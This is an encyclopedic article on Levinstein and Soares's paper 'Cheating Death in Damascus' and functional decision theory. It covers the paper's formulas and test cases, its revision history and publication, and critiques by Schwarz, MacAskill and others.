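# "Cheating Death in Damascus": its publication and its reception in philosophy and AI alignment

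## What does the paper argue?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Under its leading theories, she should maximize expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The two theories usually lead to the same choice. For example, studying for an exam raises a student's chance of passing and is also good evidence that she will pass. The theories can lead to different choices when an act is evidence of something it has no effect on.

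In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that both theories go wrong in cases of this kind, and they propose a third, functional decision theory (FDT). Ben Levinstein is a philosopher at the University of Illinois, and Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, when the first version of the paper came out in 2017. Under FDT, one should choose the act whose selection by one's decision algorithm would lead to the best expected outcome, counting everything that depends on that algorithm's output. Philosophers have disagreed about the most famous test case, Newcomb's problem, for half a century, so Levinstein and Soares base their argument on other cases, where they think the right answer is hard to deny.

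### Three formulas

*Cheating Death in Damascus* expresses each theory as a formula of the same form, a sum over all states of the world. An act *a* and a state *s* together determine an outcome, written o[a, s]. The agent has a utility function *u*, which measures how good she judges each outcome to be, and a credence function *P*, which measures her confidence in each proposition.

For EDT, the expected utility of an act is

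U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(o[a, s])

Here P(s | a) is the conditional probability of the state given the act. The agent supposes that she will in fact do *a* and works out how likely each state then is. The sum therefore reflects every correlation between act and state, whether or not the act causes the state.

CDT replaces conditioning with intervention:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To assess an act, she sets the variable for her act directly and updates only the variables downstream of it. If her act and some state of the world are correlated only because a third thing causes both, she ignores that correlation.

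FDT keeps the intervention and moves it one step back:

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her credences *P* and her graph *G*, which now has arrows for logical as well as causal influence. She imagines the procedure giving a different output and updates whatever depends on that output, which includes her own bodily act and possibly other things. The paper's slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," but the theory still tells her which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out how close this is to CDT, since the two theories use the same equation and differ only in what they count as upstream or downstream of the choice.

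Things besides an agent's act can depend on her decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the longer companion paper, explains this with the idea of subjunctive dependence. Two things are subjunctively dependent when they would vary together because both depend on the output of the same function, even without a causal link. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but both will show 7336, and anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine both displays changing. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and a different color for one would not have meant a different color for the other. Subjunctive dependence can also hold across time, so a prediction made before the agent was born can depend on what her procedure outputs today.

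The clearest example is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A follower of CDT defects because her choice can't affect her twin's. A follower of EDT cooperates because cooperating is evidence that her twin will too, and a follower of FDT cooperates because her twin runs the same procedure and would reach the same decision.

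Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with money at stake. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a clear box holding $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take it alone. EDT and FDT recommend taking one box, while CDT recommends taking both because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed. Critics object that two-boxers end up poor. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

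Whether FDT recommends one-boxing depends on how the predictor works. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye color doesn't depend on her decision procedure.

### The case against EDT

The objection to EDT is that it counts too many correlations. The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that it amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", and XOR Blackmail is a case designed to support this complaint. ("XOR" means exclusive *or*, one or the other but not both.) In the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) credit the case to earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

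A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. She receives the letter, which explains all this. Should she pay?

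An agent who follows EDT pays, because she takes the letter as given and conditions on each act. If she pays, the house must be free of termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the house must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000.

The FDT calculation starts from the fact that nothing in her decision procedure bears on whether insects are eating her house. Let *p* be the probability of termites. It stays at *p* whichever output she imagines, and the paper's sums are

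U(pay) = −1,001,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000p

Refusing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*. (The first sum is slightly harsh on payers. With a perfect predictor, a payer whose house has termites never gets the letter and so never pays. The ranking survives the correction as long as there is some chance that the house is clean.)

Being willing to pay changes when a person receives the letter but has no effect on whether the house has termites. A defender of EDT could point out that, among people who receive the letter, the payers all have sound houses and the refusers have all lost a million dollars. This is true, but only because of how the letters are sent. Suppose one house in ten has termites, and compare a thousand committed payers with a thousand committed refusers. Each group has about a hundred infested houses. The payers receive about nine hundred letters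 and pay $900,000 in total, while the refusers receive about a hundred letters and pay nothing.

A follower of CDT also refuses to pay, but for a different reason. She treats the letter as fixed and reasons that paying won't remove an infestation. A follower of FDT reasons that if she had been someone who pays, the letter might never have come, but that this wouldn't have helped her.

Older objections to EDT used the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, so that smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defense": an agent who feels the craving already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. This reply doesn't work for XOR Blackmail, because under EDT the homeowner should pay even if she knows her own mind perfectly. In later work, Isaacs and Levinstein still count XOR Blackmail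 against EDT, but they prefer a newer case of their own, partly because it needs no exotic predictor.

### The case against CDT

CDT's supposed fault is that it counts too few correlations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of CDT, introduced the story behind the paper's title to the field in 1978. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) reprints their version. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death at the door. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because Death's appointment book, which he makes up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, had the man down for Aleppo.

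Suppose the man knows about the book and follows CDT. The entry is already written, and he can't change it. If he thinks it is probably Damascus, Aleppo is the better choice. But once he notices that he is about to leave for Aleppo, he has reason to think the entry is Aleppo, which makes Damascus the better choice. When he settles on Damascus, the same reasoning favors Aleppo again. Each choice gives him a reason to switch to the other, which philosophers call instability.

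*Cheating Death in Damascus* values survival at $1,000, sets the cost of fleeing to Aleppo at $1, and assumes that Death predicts perfectly. An agent who begins 90% confident that she will stay in Damascus is also 90% confident that Death will be there, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. These values give her evidence about what she will do, so she revises her confidence and calculates again. On the account of deliberation that the causal decision theorist James Joyce defends, she stops when the two options look equally good, at a probability of .5005 for staying and .4995 for fleeing. Joyce holds that she may then do either. In the paper, she chooses with a mental coin weighted to match, which Death can also predict, so a little under half the time she pays a dollar to die in Aleppo. A follower of FDT recognizes that Death will be wherever her decision procedure sends her,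 so she stays in Damascus and saves the dollar.

A one-dollar loss is a weak objection to CDT, and Armendt thinks the instability is no difficulty for the theory, since such deliberation reaches a resting point. "Cheating Death in Damascus" therefore turns to a case with higher stakes, Random Coin, which is due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Travel is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin whose outcome Death cannot predict, which would give the agent an even chance of survival instead of certain death. Under CDT, the coin has a value of 499 and at least one of the two cities always has a value of 500 or more, so an agent who follows CDT declines the coin and dies.

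"Cheating Death in Damascus" allows that some other version of CDT might buy the coin even here. Death on Olympus is meant to rule that out. The agent can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000, as before, but anyone who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. Dying there therefore nets $500 ($1,501 minus $1,001), and surviving there nets −$1 ($1,000 minus $1,001).

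| The agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Carl, the paper's causal decision theorist, treats Death's location as settled and compares his options for each possible location. If Death is in Aleppo, climbing gets him −1 and the cities get him 0 or 1,000. If Death is in Damascus, the same holds with the cities swapped. If Death is on Olympus, climbing gets him 500 and either city gets him 1,000. Climbing is causally dominated, meaning it does worse than an alternative in every state of the world, where those states are causally independent of the choice. Deliberating can't make it the better option, because it does worse whatever Carl believes about where Death is. He may go back and forth between Aleppo and Damascus, but he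 ends up in one of them, Death is there, and he gets 0.

Fiona, who follows FDT, imagines her procedure giving each of its three outputs in turn, and Death's location changes with the output. She therefore compares only the outcomes on the diagonal of the table, which are worth 0 for Aleppo, 0 for Damascus and 500 for Olympus, and she climbs Olympus. A follower of EDT would also climb, because climbing is strong evidence that Death is on the mountain. "Cheating Death in Damascus" argues that EDT reaches this choice for the wrong reason, because it cannot distinguish this correlation from the one in XOR Blackmail.

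The dispute is over the six off-diagonal cells, where Death predicts wrongly. Carl knows that a perfect predictor rules these outcomes out, but they are why the climb looks bad to him. A committed causal decision theorist will say they still matter, because Fiona, who meets Death on her mountain, would have had 1,000 if she had gone anywhere else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that whether one act dominates another depends on what one holds fixed while imagining the switch, and that holding the prediction fixed already assumes CDT's view. The reply is sound, but it applies equally to FDT's notion of dominance. The case against CDT then rests on the judgment that someone who can reliably get 500 shouldn't settle for 0. "Cheating Death in Damascus" says that every standard version of CDT fails to get the 500, with one possible exception, an unusual version by Wolfgang Spohn that also takes one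 box in Newcomb's problem.

### What the authors concede

FDT requires the agent to imagine her decision procedure giving an output other than the one it gives. But the procedure is a fixed mathematical function, so logic determines its output on a given input. Supposing a different output therefore requires a counterlogical, a claim about what would be the case if a logical or mathematical truth were false. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced the 2017 version, compares this to picking out the biggest number among 1, 2 and 3 and then wondering what the world would be like if one of the others were the biggest. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier because one can imagine a consistent world with different physical facts and the same logic, which is impossible for a counterlogical.

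A second gap concerns predictors that run a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent instead of an exact copy. Their predictions should still vary with the agent's output, but explaining why requires an account of when two algorithms are similar enough. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that no full theory of counterlogicals or of similarity exists, and that without one, or some reformulation that avoids the need, FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects".

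"Cheating Death in Damascus" argues that its cases need very little from the missing theory of counterlogicals. Any correct account must imply that if one instance of a function gave output *a* on some input, so would another instance of the same function. That is enough to conclude that Death will be on Olympus if Fiona goes there, and that the agent's decision doesn't change whether there are termites. In practice, the agent starts with a graph that already shows what depends on her decision procedure, just as a follower of CDT starts with a graph of causes. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the parallel is imperfect, because Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for graphs with logical arrows. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory.

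The defense works well for Death on Olympus and XOR Blackmail, but less well for two later cases. In one, the philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, Fiona can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but probably only a psychopath would press it. The authors say there are several ways to model this for FDT, and choose one on which being a psychopath is just a matter of what one's algorithm would do. On that model, Fiona doesn't press the button, because pressing it would make her one of the targets.

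In Murder Lesion, an agent must decide whether to shoot a despot, knowing that a fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. The lesion can't alter the output of a fixed function, so "Cheating Death in Damascus" concludes that the problem leaves out how the lesion and the algorithm jointly produce the act. The paper fills in this detail in a way that leads Fiona to shoot, because the average over the whole population is positive (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2). It grants that other ways of filling it in would give different problems with different correct answers. In both cases, someone has to decide what depends on the algorithm before applying the formula, which is the question the missing theory would answer.

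The last concession concerns Newcomb's problem. FDT favors one-boxing, but Levinstein and Soares don't count this in its favor, because intuitions on the case are so divided that it "cannot be counted as dispositive". They rely instead on the unstable cases, where they find the verdicts relatively unambiguous. This may not persuade a philosopher who accepts two-boxing, since Death on Olympus sets dominance against an accurate predictor just as Newcomb's problem does, and she can give the same answer to both. Levinstein and Soares are betting that fewer people will want to give that answer when it means certain death and no gain. They add that if FDT became the consensus theory, one-boxing should become the consensus too.

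## How did a MIRI preprint reach The Journal of Philosophy?

Functional decision theory grew out of two proposals from 2009. One came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. *Timeless Decision Theory*, his 2010 report on it, adds correlated computations to the usual causal graphs and treats the decision-maker as one of those computations. The theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, but gives the same answer as CDT in a variant of the smoking lesion problem. The computer engineer Wei Dai put forward the other proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), on the web forum Less Wrong.

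MIRI later decided that timeless decision theory "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", meaning that the agent first takes account of what she has seen and then compares her options. An updateless agent instead compares plans that specify a response to every observation she might make, and follows the plan that looked best before she observed anything.

By 2017 people were using the name UDT for several things, including Dai's original theory, a revision called UDT 1.1 and some models that choose by searching for mathematical proofs. MIRI introduced FDT to cover much of what these had in common, with fewer philosophical commitments, and said it was easier to explain. MIRI's researchers also had views about updatelessness and about probabilities for logical claims. They thought some versions of UDT captured these views best, though none entirely satisfied them. *Cheating Death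 in Damascus* mentions in a footnote that its authors' preferred version of FDT differs from CDT in other important ways, which the paper leaves out, and refers the reader to Dai. Philosophers were therefore judging a simpler theory than the one MIRI's researchers preferred.

According to MIRI, *Cheating Death in Damascus* began as material that Yudkowsky and Soares cut from a draft of their longer paper after several rounds of comments from philosophers. They also cut a discussion of proof-based decision theory and some variants of Death in Damascus that MIRI described as "needlessly cruel to CDT".

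### The 2017 release

The paper's first academic outlet was the Formal Epistemology Workshop, a meeting for philosophers and others who study belief and choice with mathematical tools. Submissions had to be full papers of up to 6,000 words, prepared for blind review and sent by 1 December 2016, according to the call for papers posted on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics (*Formal Epistemology Workshop 2017*, 2016). MIRI dates the paper's first public version to 18 March 2017. The workshop met at the University of Washington in Seattle from 26 to 28 May, according to PhilEvents' *Formal Epistemology Workshop (FEW) 2017*.

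MIRI made bolder claims in its announcement than "Cheating Death in Damascus" does. It said that FDT gains more utility than all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. But CDT does just as well as FDT in XOR Blackmail, and EDT does just as well in Death on Olympus. In Murder Lesion, Soares and Levinstein concede that agents who shoot, as FDT recommends, may end up worse off on average than agents who don't, though they attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. Their cases support the weaker claim that each rival goes wrong in at least one case, while FDT goes wrong in none.

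MIRI also wrote that a follower of CDT will give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" fleeing from Death. The paper's own model of her deliberation doesn't support this. If survival is worth $1,000 to her and the journey costs $1, she flees a little under half the time. By the same calculation, she would flee a quarter of the time if the journey cost $500, and would stay at home if it cost $1,000 or more. Her losses can grow without limit only if the value she places on survival does too.

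### The anonymous reader

On 7 April 2017 MIRI published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an unnamed acquaintance who had written to defend mainstream game theory. The acquaintance suggests that people fail to formalize problems that contain very good predictors, not that their decision theory is wrong, and that standard methods will give the right answer once FDT has helped people formalize these problems. Soares replies that FDT and mainstream game theory still disagree about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists say that rational players defect, while two players who know that they both follow FDT cooperate. Soares thinks the usual assumption that players know each other to be rational amounts to assuming that they all follow CDT.

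The reader also doubts that Death in Damascus is a fair test. If Death is certain to find a follower of CDT, then either she is wrong about where she will go or she fails to make the best response to her own beliefs, and game theorists normally exclude both. Soares answers that the dispute is about what counts as a best response. By FDT's standard, the best response is to stay in Damascus, which she can do with accurate beliefs. He grants that plain CDT, run as a computer program, would crash or loop forever here, and that the paper should probably have been more explicit about this. The anonymized manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the authors prepared for the journal considers the possibility that CDT gives no verdict, but rejects this as a defense of CDT because a general theory of rational action has to give one.

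The reader points out that if the predictor in XOR Blackmail is never wrong, anyone who pays after getting the letter must have a house without termites. Paying therefore looks best once the letter has come, even if never paying is the best policy in advance. Soares answers that the homeowner should compare the two policies across every possible world, including those where no letter comes, and that neither policy changes the chance of termites. He adds that the example still works with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

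On this reasoning, the homeowner must not update on the letter. She has to treat "letter and no termites" as possible even though it never happens if she refuses. This is the updateless part of MIRI's view, which the paper mostly leaves in the background. The case against EDT doesn't need it, since refusing is also the right choice according to CDT.

Updatelessness matters much more in another case that Soares raises, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other. Under CDT and EDT, she should take both. Under FDT, as Soares understands it, she should leave the $1,000, because the predictor put in the $1,000,000 only after predicting that she would. The reader thinks FDT gives the best policy in advance, but that someone who cares about her own future should follow CDT once she knows her situation. Soares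 says that he has committed himself to following FDT and would take one box. Neither the workshop paper nor the journal manuscript includes this case, and a philosopher who agreed with Fiona's choice to climb Mount Olympus could well reject FDT's recommendation here.

A follower of CDT can see a reason to commit to behaving like a follower of FDT in problems that start in the future, but not in those that have already begun. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a case meant to show the harm this limit can do, and Soares repeats it to the reader. A researcher who has a wealthy AI system's source code can release a virus that would do $150 million of damage to each of them, unless the system pays $100 million to have it deactivated. The researcher releases it only if confident of being paid. A system that follows CDT pays, even if it had a chance to rewrite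 itself beforehand, because the researcher already had the code. A system that follows FDT refuses, so the researcher has no reason to release the virus. Soares admits that no such example would move a perfect follower of CDT, who by her own standards has made no mistake. He is addressing people who haven't settled on a theory and who find the outcome absurd.

### What changed before publication

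MIRI announced the acceptance on 25 November 2019. MIRI noted in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that a poll had once ranked *The Journal of Philosophy* second in quality among philosophy journals. *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in May 2020 (volume 117, issue 5, pages 237–266), a little over three years after its first release.

The authors removed mentions of MIRI from the manuscript for blind review. The workshop version acknowledges MIRI's support and names Dai's and Yudkowsky's theories as the ones FDT builds on. The manuscript replaces those names with "citations redacted", so a referee who didn't know the online discussion couldn't have learned from the text where the theory came from.

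Some of the other changes are cosmetic. Soares is the first author of the workshop version, while the published version lists Levinstein first, in alphabetical order. The abstracts of the workshop version and the manuscript say that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", while the published abstract has only "counterexamples". The argument still succeeds only if the cases defeat both theories, but the milder wording is fairer to causal decision theorists who accept the verdicts that Levinstein and Soares find absurd.

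The published abstract also omits the old closing sentence, which warned that a full specification of FDT would require a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. FDT still lacked a full specification, as the authors admit in the body of the manuscript. The cut doesn't affect the argument, but someone who reads only the published abstract won't learn that FDT is incomplete.

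The authors changed one of the decision problems much earlier, before they revised the paper for the journal. In its March 2017 announcement, MIRI lists a case called "asteroids" among those in which CDT fails, and doesn't mention Psychopath Button. The workshop version has Psychopath Button and no asteroids. This affects the balance of the argument, because Psychopath Button does little to show that CDT is wrong. The authors say that CDT gets the case "close to right", and they use it to explain FDT instead.

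The most important revision concerns how predictors work. In the workshop version, good predictors run the agent's decision procedure or something similar, which gives subjunctive dependence a simple basis. In the manuscript, Levinstein and Soares say that Death could instead look up the agent's location in a reliable appointment book, whose entries would still depend on her decision procedure.

This makes FDT apply to more cases, but it weakens the authors' claim that they need very little from the missing theory of counterlogicals. An appointment book isn't a second instance of the agent's algorithm, so the rule that instances of the same function agree doesn't explain why the entry would change with her decision. Reliability can't explain it either. The manuscript also adds a predictor who looks only at eye color, and who is reliable about blue-eyed people without depending on anyone's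 algorithm. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that FDT needs a more general account of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

Two further revisions make the argument more careful. The workshop version defines expected utility in terms of what would happen if FDT itself gave a certain output, which leaves it unclear what the theory recommends to people who don't follow it. The manuscript starts instead from MyAlgorithm, which stands for the agent's own decision algorithm, whatever that is, and then narrows the discussion to followers of FDT.

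The other revision concerns the mental coin in Death in Damascus. The workshop version assumes that a follower of CDT will choose by tossing one, because Joyce and another causal decision theorist, Frank Arntzenius, at least permit this, and because a rational agent's confidence that she will do something should match how often she does it. In the manuscript, the coin is an extra option, and a footnote explains why the agent would want its bias to match her final credences. According to the footnote, using a coin with a 60% chance of keeping her in Damascus would make staying look more attractive to her. (This is backwards, since she would think Death was probably in Damascus and would want to flee, but either way she would no longer be indifferent.) The authors add that Death on Olympus counts against CDT whether or not the agent can toss coins, so their main argument doesn't rest on this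 detail.

### MIRI's other decision theory papers

*Cheating Death in Damascus* can fairly be called MIRI's main peer-reviewed work on decision theory, in the sense of the philosophical question of which theory of choice is correct, though it isn't the only one. MIRI issued much of its decision theory itself, including Yudkowsky's 2010 report and technical reports such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with known search order*. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also began as a technical report, in 2014, and Soares and Fallenstein published a shorter version in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence. In that version, they describe two attempts to formalize reasoning about logically impossible suppositions, one using graphs and the other a search for proofs.

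MIRI's researchers also worked on cooperation between computer programs. In a paper presented at a 2014 workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that programs playing the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they read each other's source code and prove things about each other. Andrew Critch, who began his part of the research at MIRI, extended this work to programs with limited computing power in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. His article was also peer-reviewed, but it proves a theorem about programs and doesn't defend a theory of rational choice. Another line of work, on reflective oracles, concerns how agents that model each other can reach stable beliefs without circular reasoning. Soares told his anonymous reader that this research used CDT because nobody had a general algorithm for computing logical counterfactuals.

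Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper on FDT has had less success with journals. MIRI (2017) announced it on 22 October 2017, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv the same month. In September 2024 the computer science bibliography DBLP still listed it only as a preprint, and there is no sign that a philosophy journal has published it since. One journal rejected it, according to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed it and later explained his objections publicly.

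## How have academic decision theorists received it?

Few academic philosophers have written about functional decision theory at length, and the two best-known assessments, by Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, are both negative. MacAskill is a moral philosopher who calls himself "not much of a decision theorist". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he observed that many people in the rationality community, the movement around Less Wrong, took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not. He added that academics had said little about it in public.

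Some philosophers cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* without taking a side on its theory, FDT. Isaacs and Levinstein list the paper among defenses of one-boxing. They argue, against Lewis, that EDT's one-boxing doesn't by itself show that EDT manages the news, because FDT also recommends one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with news. They make the same point with Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life.

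Their own case against EDT is called Torture. John's captors flip a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First, he goes through two rounds, in each of which a light flashes. Each flash is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red, and his captors then erase his memory of the round. He now sees red, doesn't know which round it is, and is certain that he always decides the same way.

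If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, the sequence is either red and red, which leaves the probability at 90%, or green and red, which lowers it to 50%. If he thought these equally likely, for example, his confidence would be 70%. EDT therefore recommends paying, though the dollar buys only a less informative light. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar. But the argument depends on a disputed view of evidence. Some philosophers hold that John learns from seeing red only that at least one flash is red, and on that view paying doesn't improve his outlook.

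A dissertation on Ahmed's Random Coin, which Ahmed calls Dicing with Death, more directly challenges the paper's use of the case. It counts Soares and Levinstein among several authors who accept that the case defeats CDT and then propose a replacement. The dissertation disputes that the case defeats CDT, examining Death's extraordinary powers of prediction and whether randomizing should be an option at all.

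### The referee's objections

Schwarz's objections come from his report on Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper. He says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions, but that the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, weakly argued and poorly connected to the existing literature. For instance, it didn't mention Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, though both respond to similar cases. Schwarz denies that the journal rejected the paper because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders, and points out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

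Some of Schwarz's complaints have little force against *Cheating Death in Damascus*. For example, he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the question of what would happen if an agent chose an option with the question of what would happen if FDT recommended it. The answers differ when an agent in Newcomb's problem can see that the second box is empty. If she took only that box, she would get nothing, but if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have put a million dollars in it. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about the first question and rely on the second. Levinstein and Soares's formula already relies on the second, since it intervenes on the output of the decision procedure.

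His objection to supposing a mathematical falsehood applies to both papers. Levinstein and Soares admit that they have no theory of such suppositions, and Schwarz explains why one may be hard to find. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, as when they prove that there is no largest prime. They accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona's procedure in fact sends her up Mount Olympus, then by the mathematicians' standard, supposing that it sends her to Aleppo implies that Death is in Aleppo, but also that he is in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares's minimal rule, that instances of one function agree, gives the first result, but they need something more to block the second.

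Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the laws of probability. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing the false output, but some of those truths entail that the supposition is false. It is also unclear whether her procedure would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to this one. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

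He wonders why the agent can't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which could be true. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay posted on Less Wrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a related repair, in which the agent asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm takes one box. The essay argues that this brings back the fault FDT was meant to avoid. If a gene makes people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene, then learning what her algorithm does gives her evidence about whether she has the gene. She would take one box for the sake of that evidence, much as a follower of EDT would.

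Another of Schwarz's objections applies to the main evidence in "Cheating Death in Damascus". Yudkowsky and Soares cite Dicing with Death as a case that CDT gets wrong, and Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would disagree. He knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he considers problematic, and he suspects that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. Levinstein and Soares need the verdict on Dicing with Death to be relatively uncontroversial. They also offer Death on Olympus, which the published parts of Schwarz's report don't discuss.

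### Does FDT do better?

*Cheating Death in Damascus* says in its abstract that followers of FDT will "outperform CDT and EDT agents" when predictors are accurate. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures performance. Suppose a reliable predictor threatens to publish a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. Unlike in XOR Blackmail, paying would prevent the harm. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse receive fewer threats, but among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better. Schwarz would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better by that measure. He grants that he can't prove it is the right one.

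He adds that one can design an agent who resists blackmail while still following CDT. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, CDT recommends refusing. If she cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own, it recommends cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it almost never arise.

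His most unusual case is Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, so FDT tells him to have the child. A follower of CDT reasons that he already exists, stays childless and has a much better life.

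One reader objected that the case is impossible if father and son are certain to decide alike. On that assumption, each ancestor exists only because his father chose misery, but the first in the line had no such father and so no reason to choose it. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be only probably the same, which removes the contradiction. He couldn't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in that version.

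It is less clear that Schwarz's case works against Levinstein and Soares's version. In their formula, the procedure runs on the agent's credences and his graph of what depends on what. A real father's credences and graph would have differed from his son's. Whether the father's output would still vary with the son's depends on an account of similarity between algorithms, which is missing. If Schwarz stipulates that father and son have the same credences and graph, Levinstein and Soares's version has the same problem.

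### Bomb

MacAskill also wrote mainly about Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, though he had read a revised version of "Cheating Death in Damascus". In his best-known case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, left a note telling the agent that the prediction was Right and the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

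CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if her algorithm chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too and the box would be empty. He thinks this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff.

The calculation is different before the prediction. A person disposed to take Left, with or without the note, burns once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while a person disposed to take Right always pays $100. Taking Left is then the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, defends taking Left on this basis. He holds that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind how agents get into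 it, and should judge them by the probabilities at that earlier point.

MacAskill argued against this standard of judging a choice by the agent's earlier beliefs. If someone used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus, he said, the standard would have her choose avocado. Demski replied that she should compare policies, and that even by her earlier beliefs, choosing whichever filling she turns out to like is better than always choosing avocado. This answers the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best policy does not prescribe the best act.

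A MIRI employee who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" attacked Guaranteed Payoffs with a bet. A good predictor offers a fair coin flip, staking $2 against the agent's $1. If she wins, the predictor pays only if he predicted that she would have paid after losing. She calls heads and the coin lands tails. Paying now certainly costs her $1 and gains her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs tells her to back out. But someone who backs out never collects from a perfect predictor, and her expected gain is zero. Someone who pays can expect

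½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

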